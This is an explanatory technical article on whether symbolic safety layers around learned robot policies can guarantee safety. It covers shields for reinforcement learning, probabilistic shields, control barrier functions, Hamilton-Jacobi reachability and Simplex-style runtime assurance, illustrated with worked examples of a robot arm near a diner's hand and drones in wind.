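# Whether Symbolic Safety Layers Around Learned Policies Can Guarantee the Safety of Robots

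## What a safety guarantee for a robot says

A robot senses its surroundings, computes what to do and moves. Researchers call such a machine an embodied agent, to distinguish it from software whose outputs stay on a screen. Engineers used to write separate programs for perception, planning and control, but in a growing number of robots a neural network does most of this computing. The network is called a learned policy. It maps what the robot senses, and sometimes an instruction, to actions. Its behaviour comes from training data, which makes it hard to verify. Nobody can inspect a few billion weights and work out what a robot arm will do when someone reaches in front of it.

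One response is to leave the network unchanged and surround it with something people can check. A safety layer is any component outside the learned policy that can check, change or block what the policy proposes. Symbolic safety layers use explicit rules, states or equations, so mathematicians or computers can prove theorems about them. Engineers and AI researchers disagree about how safe such theorems make the robot. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "guarantee", which can refer to several different promises.

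Suppose a robot arm beside a dining table is told to "clear the table" while a person is still sitting there, with plates and a half-full glass on the table. A camera watches the scene, and sensors in the joints report the arm's posture. The arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes the usual design. An image encoder converts the picture into numerical features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into robot commands, often several at a time. Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the actions those people took. One important collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds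 about a million such demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot.

That training objective has no term for the person's hand. If the demonstrators kept clear of hands, the network probably will too in scenes that resemble theirs, but it is hard to tell beforehand how close the resemblance has to be. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI* that one VLA's success rate on a standard benchmark fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when testers changed the camera's viewpoint. Unlike a bad paragraph, which a filter can discard after a model writes it, an action that has broken a glass can't be undone.

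### States, models and what counts as unsafe

The state is the list of quantities that determines what can happen next. For the arm, these are its joint angles and speeds, the position of the glass and how full it is, and the position and speed of the person's hand. The camera provides only an image, so a program has to estimate the state from it, and the estimate will contain errors.

Engineers compute a safety layer from a model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model as a function f(x, u, w) that gives the next state. In this function, x is the present state, u is the command to the motors, and w represents what the robot does not control, such as the person's movements and the model's inaccuracies.

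A specification states formally which states or sequences of events the robot must avoid, and an unsafe state is a state that the specification forbids. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer-assisted car racing, defines unsafe states through a margin, a number that drops below zero when the car has left the track or touched another car. For the arm, the margin could be the distance between gripper and hand, minus ten centimetres. The same paper describes the stated operating conditions as a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers, since they settle when the robot has to be safe at all. (One seated adult and normal lighting, say. A toddler on the table might fall outside the contract.)

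A positive margin now does not guarantee that the robot can keep it positive. Suppose the gripper is 30 cm from a resting hand and moving straight towards it at 1 metre per second, and that in the model the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared but cannot swerve. The gripper needs v²/2a, or 25 cm, to stop, but only 20 cm remain before it crosses the ten-centimetre line. No command can prevent the violation, even though the margin is still positive. At 0.8 metres per second, the gripper would need 16 cm and could still stop in time.

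The safe set consists of the states from which, according to the model, the robot can avoid unsafe states for ever. In this toy case it contains every state whose distance to the hand is at least 0.10 + v²/4 metres. If the hand can move too, the set shrinks. The set is useful because from each state inside it, some permitted command leads to another state inside it, a property that Schoellig and colleagues call control invariance.

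That definition covers only what is safe according to the model, and the real arm can differ from the model. For example, with a stack of plates in the gripper, the arm might brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared. In the state at 30 cm and 0.8 metres per second, which was comfortably safe without the plates, it would now need just over 21 cm to stop. The theorem about the safe set is still true, but it applies only to the arm without plates.

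A robot's behavior can also be harmful without counting as "unsafe". Gao and colleagues distinguish hazards (conditions that may cause harm), constraints (requirements on the robot) and violations (failures to meet those requirements). Scalding tea in the glass is a hazard, but if nobody wrote a constraint about tipping the glass, the arm can pour the tea into the person's lap without committing a violation.

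### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements into two classes, using terms that Leslie Lamport introduced to the study of programs in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. A finite recording can prove that a robot violated a safety property, but not that it violated a liveness property. For example, thirty seconds of video can show that the gripper hit the hand, but no video, however long, can show that the arm will never clear the table, because it might start in the next second.

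A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Clear the table within ten minutes" is a safety property because a recording of those ten minutes shows whether the robot succeeded. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, also classes a drone's thirty-minute delivery limit as a safety property.

Most theorems about safety layers concern safety properties, many of which an arm that never moves would trivially satisfy. A layer can protect liveness indirectly by keeping the robot out of states from which it cannot succeed. In the overview's example, a drone must not drain its battery before it reaches its destination. Making the robot finish is harder because the layer would have to force particular actions, and at any given moment the policy might have been about to finish the job unaided.

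### Where a layer can attach

A symbolic planner can sit above the policy and decide what the robot does next. It finds sequences of named actions using explicit rules about their preconditions and effects. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, give the example of a factory robot that fastens a screw. Their planner splits the job into picking, aligning, inserting, tightening and verifying, looks up the torque limit for that thread and material (0.6 newton-metres), and checks the sequence against the rules before the robot moves. At the dining table, a planner could enforce the rules that the glass goes before the plates and that no route crosses over the person's lap. Wickramarachchi and colleagues say that a computer can check such plans "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions", so a plan that passes may still be unsafe if the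 person then reaches for the glass.

A filter between the policy and the motors can examine each command. It passes harmless commands through and replaces the rest, perhaps with a slower version of the same movement or a fallback such as braking. The filter's theorem does not cover how the policy chose the command. The main attraction is that engineers can verify a filter of modest size and leave the policy's billions of weights unverified. Shields, which engineers compute from a finite model, and barrier filters, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe set, both work in this position. These filters cover physical quantities, so they would let an arm carry hot tea over someone's lap if it stayed within the speed limit. They therefore cannot replace the planner, and Gao and colleagues argue that a check on plans cannot replace a filter either.

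Training is the third point at which developers can add protection. They can let a shield block dangerous actions while the policy learns, or they can assign a score to each risky event and require the expected total to stay under a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it even if the robot strikes someone's hand in a particular run. After training, the limit no longer restrains the robot unless developers also keep a safety layer in place at run time.

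### Three kinds of guarantee

An absolute guarantee holds for every disturbance included in the model. For example, the gripper stays at least ten centimetres away however the person moves within the modelled limits. Such a guarantee can be very restrictive because it must hold for rare movements as well as common ones. If the model sets no limit on the speed of the person's hand, the arm may have no permitted action near the table.

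A probabilistic guarantee holds under a model that assigns probabilities to disturbances. The layer allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains why the number of steps has to be finite: given unlimited time, an event with even a tiny constant probability per step happens almost surely. If a robot takes ten steps a second and each carries a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is about 3.5% in an hour and about 97% in a hundred hours.

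A statistical guarantee comes from running the robot repeatedly and counting failures. Suppose the arm clears the table N times without harm, in independent runs drawn from the conditions it will work in. If the true probability of harm per run were p, the probability of N clean runs would be (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of roughly 3/N, with 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues give exact bounds of 13.9% after twenty clean runs and 5.8% after fifty. The calculation needs no model of the arm and covers any harm that the testers would notice. However, getting the bound below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the result no longer holds if the kitchen, the camera or the policy changes.

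### An accounting of harm

Absolute and probabilistic guarantees both depend on assumptions. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) write each requirement as an implication, which states that if the assumed conditions hold, the required ones hold too. A component therefore cannot violate its requirement once its assumptions have failed. In their case study, a simulated warehouse robot has to keep 0.40 m away from a worker who crosses its route. The perception program reports people's positions within a stated error, but only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and the laser scan to line up. If the controller turns the robot too fast, it can no longer rely on those reports. The robot can then come too close to the worker even though every component met its written requirement. The robot's own behaviour can therefore break the assumptions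 behind a guarantee, as can outside conditions such as weather or lighting.

When a simulated run fails, Damera and colleagues trace the failure to the condition that broke. The same bookkeeping works for probabilities. Harm can follow a failed assumption: the camera misses the hand, or the plates are heavier than the model allows. It can occur because the robot violates its specification although all assumptions hold. Or the assumptions hold, the robot obeys the specification, and someone gets hurt in a way that the specification does not forbid. No other route exists, so

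P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(the robot violates the specification while the assumptions hold) + P(harm that the specification does not forbid).

A proof bounds only the middle term. Engineers need different evidence for the other terms, such as measurements of the camera system, trial runs, accident records, and judgement about what belongs in the specification.

This example of the sum uses invented numbers, counted per 10,000 table-clearings. The camera system loses track of the hand in 15 runs, and the arm lifts more than the model allows in 5. The layer has a probabilistic guarantee of at most 1 violation. Hazards that the specification omits, such as hot drinks and broken glass, hurt someone in 8 runs. The number of runs in which someone is hurt is therefore at most 15 + 5 + 1 + 8 = 29. Replacing the probabilistic guarantee with an absolute one lowers this bound to 28. Halving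 the camera system's failure rate instead lowers it to 21.5.

Without the layer, if the policy entered an unsafe state in 200 runs, the bound would rise to 208. On these figures the layer is well worth having, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures the proof does not cover. These are upper bounds, and presumably nobody gets hurt in most runs where the camera loses the hand. A test captures harm from all three sources at once, but fifty runs without harm would show only that the rate is below 580 in 10,000, which is consistent with the arm having the layer or not. Showing by testing alone that the rate is below 29 in 10,000 would take about 1,030 runs with no harm in any of them.

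### Four positions

Some researchers hold that verified layers can suffice. The most ambitious version of this view, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a verifier to derive a quantitative guarantee from a world model and a safety specification. Industrial robotics traditionally relies on small certified safety functions, such as a monitored stop, which meet a required level of reliability and work whatever the policy proposes. A third camp thinks that a policy must learn safety and that developers must then measure it. One example is SafeVLA, a training method that penalises risky behaviour; Gao and colleagues report that it lowered the total penalty without reducing task success. Sceptics answer that proofs about the physical world promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that one proposal would need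 "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

The four camps disagree about whether the robot knows its state, whether anyone can specify unsafe states correctly, and whether a safe and useful action exists. If the robot's estimate of its state is wrong, one of the guarantee's assumptions fails. If the specification leaves out an unsafe state, the robot can cause harm without violating the guarantee. If no safe and useful action exists, the layer may find no solution while the arm is already moving towards the hand, or it may permit the robot only to stand still, which leaves the plates on the table.

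## Shields computed from a finite model

AI researchers took up shields because in reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error, and some of the errors will do damage. At each step the program, called the agent, picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns an observation and a number, the reward. Over many episodes, training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the expected total reward. The agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. For example, a drone that has never hit a building has no data about such collisions, so it may hit one while exploring.

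Subtracting a penalty for every crash does not guarantee safety, because the agent must crash to learn from the penalty. Even after training, a policy that takes a short cut and occasionally crashes may score well, since the penalty is only one term in the total reward. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Larger penalties can also hinder learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an unshielded agent given large penalties in a simulated grid world never reached the reward that an agent with ordinary penalties achieved. Constrained reinforcement learning caps only the expected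 total of such penalties, so an individual run can still end in a crash.

Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield that interferes only when the learner's choice is unsafe. The shield is computed only from a specification and a finite model of the environment, so the same shield works for a lookup table, a deep network or a half-trained policy.

The model can also be much smaller than a model of the whole task. For the delivery drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collisions depend on the wind and on where the buildings are, so the model can leave out the temperature and the destination. The shield enforces the few rules that someone can write down, and the network learns the rest of the task.

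### Listing safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the agent still makes the final decision, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that can do this. A post-shield requires no changes to the policy and works even if training has already finished, so it would suit a company that buys a VLA and cannot retrain it.

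When the shield overwrites an action during training, the reward can be credited to the wrong action. If the agent proposes "forward", the shield executes "brake", and the training program credits "forward" with the reward, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward its replacement earned. If the proposal gets that reward, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield always replaces them. Punishment makes such proposals rarer but doesn't rule them out, so either way the shield has to stay on after training. The team also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for rejected ones found the best path.

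### Solving the safety game

A program finds out which actions are safe by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the action and response determine the next state. For an absolute guarantee, the program treats the environment as an opponent that may respond in any way the model permits, however improbable.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid on which columns have numbers and rows have letters. Buildings occupy some cells, and a wind from the south-west can push the drone off course. If the drone flies north from 3A, it arrives either in 3B, as intended, or in 4B. The computation runs backwards from the crashes:

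1. Mark every unsafe state. Here these are the cells with buildings, including 5A and 5B.
2. Find every state in which each available action has some reply that leads to a marked state. Mark these too, as dangerous. Cell 4A is one. Flying north should take the drone to 4B, but the wind can carry it into 5B. Flying east takes it into 5A or 5B. (The worked fragment of the grid includes only these two actions.)
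3. Repeat with the larger set of marked states. From 3A, north leads to 3B or 4B, and east leads to 4A or 4B. Once 4B has a mark, both actions have a bad reply, so 3A gets one as well, even though it is two moves from a building.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing.

If U is the set of unsafe states and Dₖ the set of marked states after k rounds, then

D₀ = U, and Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action, some reply leads from s into Dₖ}.

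Because there are finitely many states, the process must stop, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the game. On the drone grid, the marks spread to cells three moves from a building. The unmarked states form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. Every unmarked state has at least one action whose possible replies all lead to unmarked states, because otherwise the next round would have marked it. The shield permits exactly those actions. A drone in 4A is like the gripper that was moving too fast to stop in time, except that a favourable wind may still save the drone.

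The same method handles rules about time. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, while up to one litre flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game for this tank has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the other numbers and is not written in the specification. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, which may add six litres.

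They proved two theorems about these shields. The first is that the system never enters an unsafe state, and the shield always allows at least one action, as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. The second is that the shield interferes minimally. It blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything that has happened so far, in which a violation might follow no matter what the agent did next. A more lenient shield would therefore be wrong in at least one environment that the model allows.

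The correctness theorem depends on a rule that the agent wins the game if the environment does something outside the model. The theorem therefore stops applying once a gust is stronger than those modelled.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

If the opponent can make sensors and motors fail at will, there may be no safe action. A probabilistic shield replaces the opponent with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to each next state with a known probability. The designer chooses a horizon of h steps and a risk threshold ε.

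Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise x₀(s) = 0, and for longer horizons

xₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The shield permits an action if the sum for that action is at most ε. Suppose that the wind takes over in 5% of moves and that the horizon is a single move. In cell 4A, flying north then has a risk of 0.05 and flying east a risk of 1. A shield with ε = 0.05 permits north. With ε = 0.03 it permits neither, and a fallback such as landing has to take over, if the drone has one.

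The minimum in the formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. Another example in the article shows what happens when the agent doesn't. An agent passes through four states in a row. In each it can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which ends in disaster with probability 0.1. The specification requires the probability of disaster within four steps to be at most 0.1, so a policy may take B once.

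The shield permits B in the first state because the risk is 0.1 now and zero afterwards if the agent takes only A from then on. The calculation gives the same result in the second state, since the shield keeps no record of earlier risks. The shield therefore lets the agent take B four times, which makes the chance of disaster 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, more than three times the threshold. With twenty such steps, the chance would be 88%.

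The article acknowledges this "clear downside" and accepts it. An agent that has survived its first B is no worse off than one that took A, and blocking B now would restrict it because of a danger that has passed. The article adds that policies that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding B altogether would work in this example, but in models where every action carries some risk, a ban on risky actions would often leave the agent with nothing to do. This reasoning makes sense for an agent deciding what to do next, but it is less reassuring for a person who has to sit beside the robot through all four steps. Anyone who adds up the chances of harm from failed assumptions, violations and omissions cannot use ε as the figure for violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced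 the idea, had already warned that a series of bad choices could break the specification with high probability.

### What a stricter guarantee costs

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can keep every policy under the threshold while leaving all safe policies unchanged.

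Their argument uses a threshold of 0.5 and a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, has an acceptable risk of 50%, so the shield has to allow it. But a shield that permits both fatal actions also allows a policy that chooses them on both sides, which is certain to end in disaster. When the coin comes up left, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done on the right. The problem disappears with a threshold of zero, which is why absolute shields can be both correct and minimally interfering.

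*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) obtains a strict guarantee by giving the agent a risk budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the threshold. Whenever it acts, it assigns a new budget to each state that might come next. The probability-weighted average of these new budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its own minimum risk, which is 1 for an unsafe state.

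In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the disaster state uses up 0.1 × 1, so the budget q for the surviving branch must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q ≤ 0.1. That makes q = 0, and the agent has to take A from then on. If it takes A first, it keeps the 0.1 for later. A policy trained under these rules provably reaches an unsafe state with probability no higher than the threshold, both during and after training.

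This means the learner has to search a larger space, since every state now includes a budget and every action includes a plan for using it. In most of the simulated tasks, it learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It was much slower on the tasks with a bridge across lava, because it had to discover that the direct route was too risky.

*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which gives each step an allowance of risk and limits the total to ε. If a backup policy is safe enough from the start, the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In a run with no fixed end, the allowances have to shrink towards zero, so the learned policy gets less and less freedom. Heck and colleagues instead build a shield gradually from records of earlier runs, adding a permission only after checking that the shield as a whole still respects the threshold. This shield is safe and permits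 much more than one that assumes the worst about every branch, but it may need a very large set of records.

### What the experiments found

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two simulated drone experiments. In one, the agent has to deliver packages on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision, and it lists the safe actions beforehand. The agent gains reward for reaching the target and loses some for each violation and a little for each step. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task in much less time than the unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but only after colliding many times.

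The other experiment had no second drone, but in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the agent's drone. It used a horizon of 20 steps and compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with no shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around. The two agents that could take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the other two.

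The shielded agent never crashed in the first experiment, as expected, because the theorem implies this and the simulated drones moved on the same grid that the model described. The more informative finding is that the agent could be safe without performing worse. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shielded agent did not have to learn it. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations. An unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while shielded cars never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, their shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface for oxygen, and the score stayed about the same. But shields can also slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from the states it can no longer visit.

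A shield with a finite horizon can act too late, as experiments with Pac-Man illustrate. Jansen and colleagues gave their shield a horizon of ten steps and measured how often the agent won during training. The shield raised the win rate from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts, the win rate was zero with or without the shield. The mazes also differed in size, so the number of ghosts may not account for all of the decline. Several ghosts can encircle Pac-Man, and by the time capture is less than ten steps away, it may be too late to escape.

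### Unknown probabilities and hidden states

In all these experiments, the shield had a good model. The overview article lists dependence on the model, and on a vision system that classifies objects correctly, among the drawbacks of shielding.

A model that includes the right events still needs their probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated them from simulated data, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed their safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. They then built shields that assume the worst probabilities within a statistical margin of error. Those shields met the threshold, except in some cases where the margins were so wide that no shield could. With little data, they were so cautious that the agent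 earned less reward.

More data solves only part of the problem, because no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. Their method therefore has to assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Either assumption is easy to justify for a board game but much harder for a person at a dining table, who might do something once in ten thousand meals. *ProSh* (2025) attaches risk budgets to states without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate.

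The shields described so far also need to know exactly which state the robot is in. If sensors reveal only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Finding good policies for such models is hard, and some questions about them are undecidable, so no program can answer them in every case. A shield can still restrict the robot to actions that are provably safe in every state compatible with the observations so far. If a stack of plates hides the person's hand from the camera, the shield has to allow for every place the hand could have reached since the camera last saw it, and the longer the hand stays hidden, the fewer movements it can permit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Carr and colleagues (2023) in which such shields guaranteed safety in non-trivial examples. The guarantee still requires the true state to be among those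 that the shield considers.

### From grids to robots

According to Pranger and Könighofer, reinforcement learning researchers rarely use shields, even though the theory is well developed, partly because the existing software did not fit into their programs and partly because most of them lack the expertise to write a model. Pranger and Könighofer built a Python library, TempestPy, to address the software problem. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, and the library computes the risk of every action in every state before training starts. If no action meets the threshold, the library permits the least risky ones, so it does not enforce the threshold in the most dangerous states.

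For simple grid worlds, companion software also generates the model automatically. Because the model then matches the simulation by construction, these worlds are useful for learning about shielding but poorly suited to testing how it performs when the model is wrong. The library handles only small state spaces so far. Its developers plan to add automatic models for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator.

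Other researchers have tried to use the shield less often. Pranger and Könighofer describe a method by Corsi and colleagues (2024) called verification-guided shielding. A verifier first analyses the neural network to find the regions of the state space where its actions may be unsafe, and the shield is active only in those regions. The method requires verifying the network, which nobody can do for a large VLA.

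Robots are a late addition to this research. Alshiekh, Jansen and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. The overview article mentions a few applications to robotics and driving, including work by Ji and colleagues (2021) on a flexible robot arm, and calls them first steps.

Much of the difficulty is the size of the model. According to the article, current methods can handle billions of states. Jansen and colleagues handled about 10¹² states for Pac-Man by running some 270,000 separate computations on small pieces of the model, without ever building the whole. This took more than five hours. A model of a robot arm with seven joints that distinguishes 20 angles and 10 speeds for each joint has 200⁷ states, or about 10¹⁶, without including the glass or the person's hand.

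Designers can shrink the model by keeping only what matters for safety. The shield for the simulated car only had to track which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away. For the arm, it might be enough to track the distance to the hand and the speed of approach, in bands of five centimetres and a few speed levels. But the shield must then treat every point in a band like the worst one. At 0.8 metres per second, the toy arm from earlier needs to be at least 26 cm from the hand to stop in time. A gripper 29 cm away is safe, but it shares a band with one at 25 cm, so the shield has to count both as dangerous. Narrower bands rule out fewer safe positions but increase the number of states. Barrier filters avoid this trade-off by treating distance and speed as continuous quantities.

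## Barrier functions and reachable sets for continuous motion

A program that solves a safety game visits every state, which is impossible when distance and speed can take any value, because there are infinitely many states. Engineers instead choose a function of the state, h(x), that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and prove a limit on how fast h can fall. If h starts at or above zero and can never drop below it, the robot stays in the safe set.

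### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

The idea goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. If the controller is fixed, the state moves according to dx/dt = f(x). Under mild conditions, a state that starts in the region where h ≥ 0 never leaves it if h is not decreasing anywhere on the region's edge. In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function that is non-negative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and that cannot go from non-negative to negative as the system moves. Finding one proves that the system is safe without computing its trajectories.

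A certificate checks a controller that already exists. A safety layer also has to choose commands, and for that engineers use a control barrier function. According to Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, h qualifies if in every state some available command u achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = k·h, where k is a gain measured per second.

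Well inside the safe set, the right-hand side is far below zero, so the robot may approach the edge quickly. At the edge it is zero, so h must not decrease, which is Nagumo's condition. With the linear choice, h(t) can never drop below h(0)·e^(−kt), so it stays positive if it starts positive. Earlier definitions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. Under that rule, a gripper could never move closer to a person's hand, even from across the room. The newer condition also helps if something pushes the robot out of the safe set, because h is then negative, the right-hand side is positive, and h must rise. Ames and colleagues proved that the state then returns towards the safe set, provided that commands satisfying the condition still exist outside it.

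### The smallest change to the policy's command

The barrier filter takes the policy's proposal and solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over the available commands u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −k·h(x).

The expression on the left of the constraint is dh/dt, written out using the model f. The filter leaves a proposed command unchanged if it meets the constraint, and otherwise picks the nearest command that does. In most robot models the command enters f linearly, so finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. The filter needs only the policy's proposed command, so AEGIS and similar systems can apply it to the output of a VLA.

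Suppose the policy controls the gripper's velocity directly, and the keep-out boundary is the line ten centimetres from the person's hand. Let h be the gripper's distance from that boundary and let k be 10 per second. If the gripper approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the constraint becomes v ≤ 10h. The filter therefore caps the approach speed at 0.5 metres per second when the gripper is 5 cm from the boundary, and at 0.1 when it is 1 cm away. If the policy proposes approaching at 0.8 metres per second from 5 cm away while moving sideways at 0.4, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and doesn't change the sideways motion, which does not affect h.

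If the person's hand also moves towards the gripper at 0.2 metres per second, the cap at 5 cm falls to 0.3. At 1 cm it becomes −0.1, so the gripper has to back away.

### Allowing for braking distance

Motors cannot change an arm's velocity instantly. The toy arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 cm to stop from 1 metre per second. If it is moving at that speed 20 cm from the boundary, it cannot stop in time. A barrier h that measures only distance still has the value 0.2 there, and the rule v ≤ 10h would let the arm speed up to 2 metres per second. This does not contradict the theorem about barrier functions, because distance alone is not a barrier function for this arm.

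The remedy is to subtract the braking distance. Let d be the distance to the boundary and let u now be the arm's acceleration towards it, which can be no lower than −a. Define

h = d − v²/2a.

Since d shrinks at rate v and v changes at rate u,

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)·u = −v(1 + u/a).

Full braking (u = −a) makes this zero, so the arm can always satisfy the condition where h ≥ 0. Rearranging the condition gives the filter's rule, u ≤ a(k·h/v − 1). With k = 10 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the arm may hold its speed at 35 cm from the boundary. At 30 cm it must brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 25 cm it must brake as hard as it can. At 20 cm the new barrier is −0.05, which correctly indicates that the arm can no longer stop before the boundary. The rule then requires braking at 3 metres per second squared, which this arm cannot do, so the optimisation has no solution.

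Ames and colleagues derived a barrier of this form to keep a simulated car within 0.9 metres of the centre of its lane. They had run into the same difficulty with a cruise control that had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The filter kept the distance but braked and accelerated harder than their comfort limits allowed, so they built those limits into a new barrier. Car-following is simple enough to derive such a barrier by hand, but they called the design of barrier functions for more complicated machines with limited motors an open question.

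### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the hand derivation with a numerical calculation. Like the computation of a shield, it solves a game against an opponent that controls the disturbances. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The program steers one and treats the other as the opponent.

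Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x. Let Vₙ(x) be the lowest margin that will occur over the next n short time steps if the robot makes the best moves and the disturbance w takes the worst values. Then V₀ = ℓ and

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of [ min over w of Vₙ(next state) ] }.

The opponent chooses w after seeing u, so the result is a worst case. As the time steps get shorter, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. The disturbance can force a violation from any state where V is negative. All other states form the largest safe set the model allows over that time span. V also determines the best evasive command in each state. For the braking arm, with no disturbance and a long enough time span, the calculation gives V = d − v²/2a, the same function as before.

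A filter based on V can let the policy run until V is almost zero and then switch to the evasive command. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods by using such a value function as a barrier, so the filter can intervene gradually.

V is hard to compute for robots with many state variables because the standard method stores it on a grid, and each additional variable multiplies the number of cells. A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10¹² cells, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ cells. A barrier filter avoids this problem because it evaluates h only at the robot's current state, but somebody has to find h first.

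Faster hardware has helped with small problems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handled a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional one, with 31 grid points per dimension, in 16 milliseconds. Earlier robots typically relied on sets computed beforehand, which took minutes or hours. A set recomputed during operation can reflect the current wind or, at the dining table, the weight of the plates the arm has just picked up. With 51 points per dimension, however, the four-dimensional problem took 0.22 seconds, too long for a control loop that runs 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that beyond four dimensions they "only move the constants". They propose the solver as a guard for VLAs, but their closed-loop demonstration used a simulated fleet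 of firefighting drones.

### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses two complete controllers, one that performs well but is unverified and a simple, verified backup. A monitor lets the unverified controller act as long as the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup. Engineers call this monitoring and switching runtime assurance.

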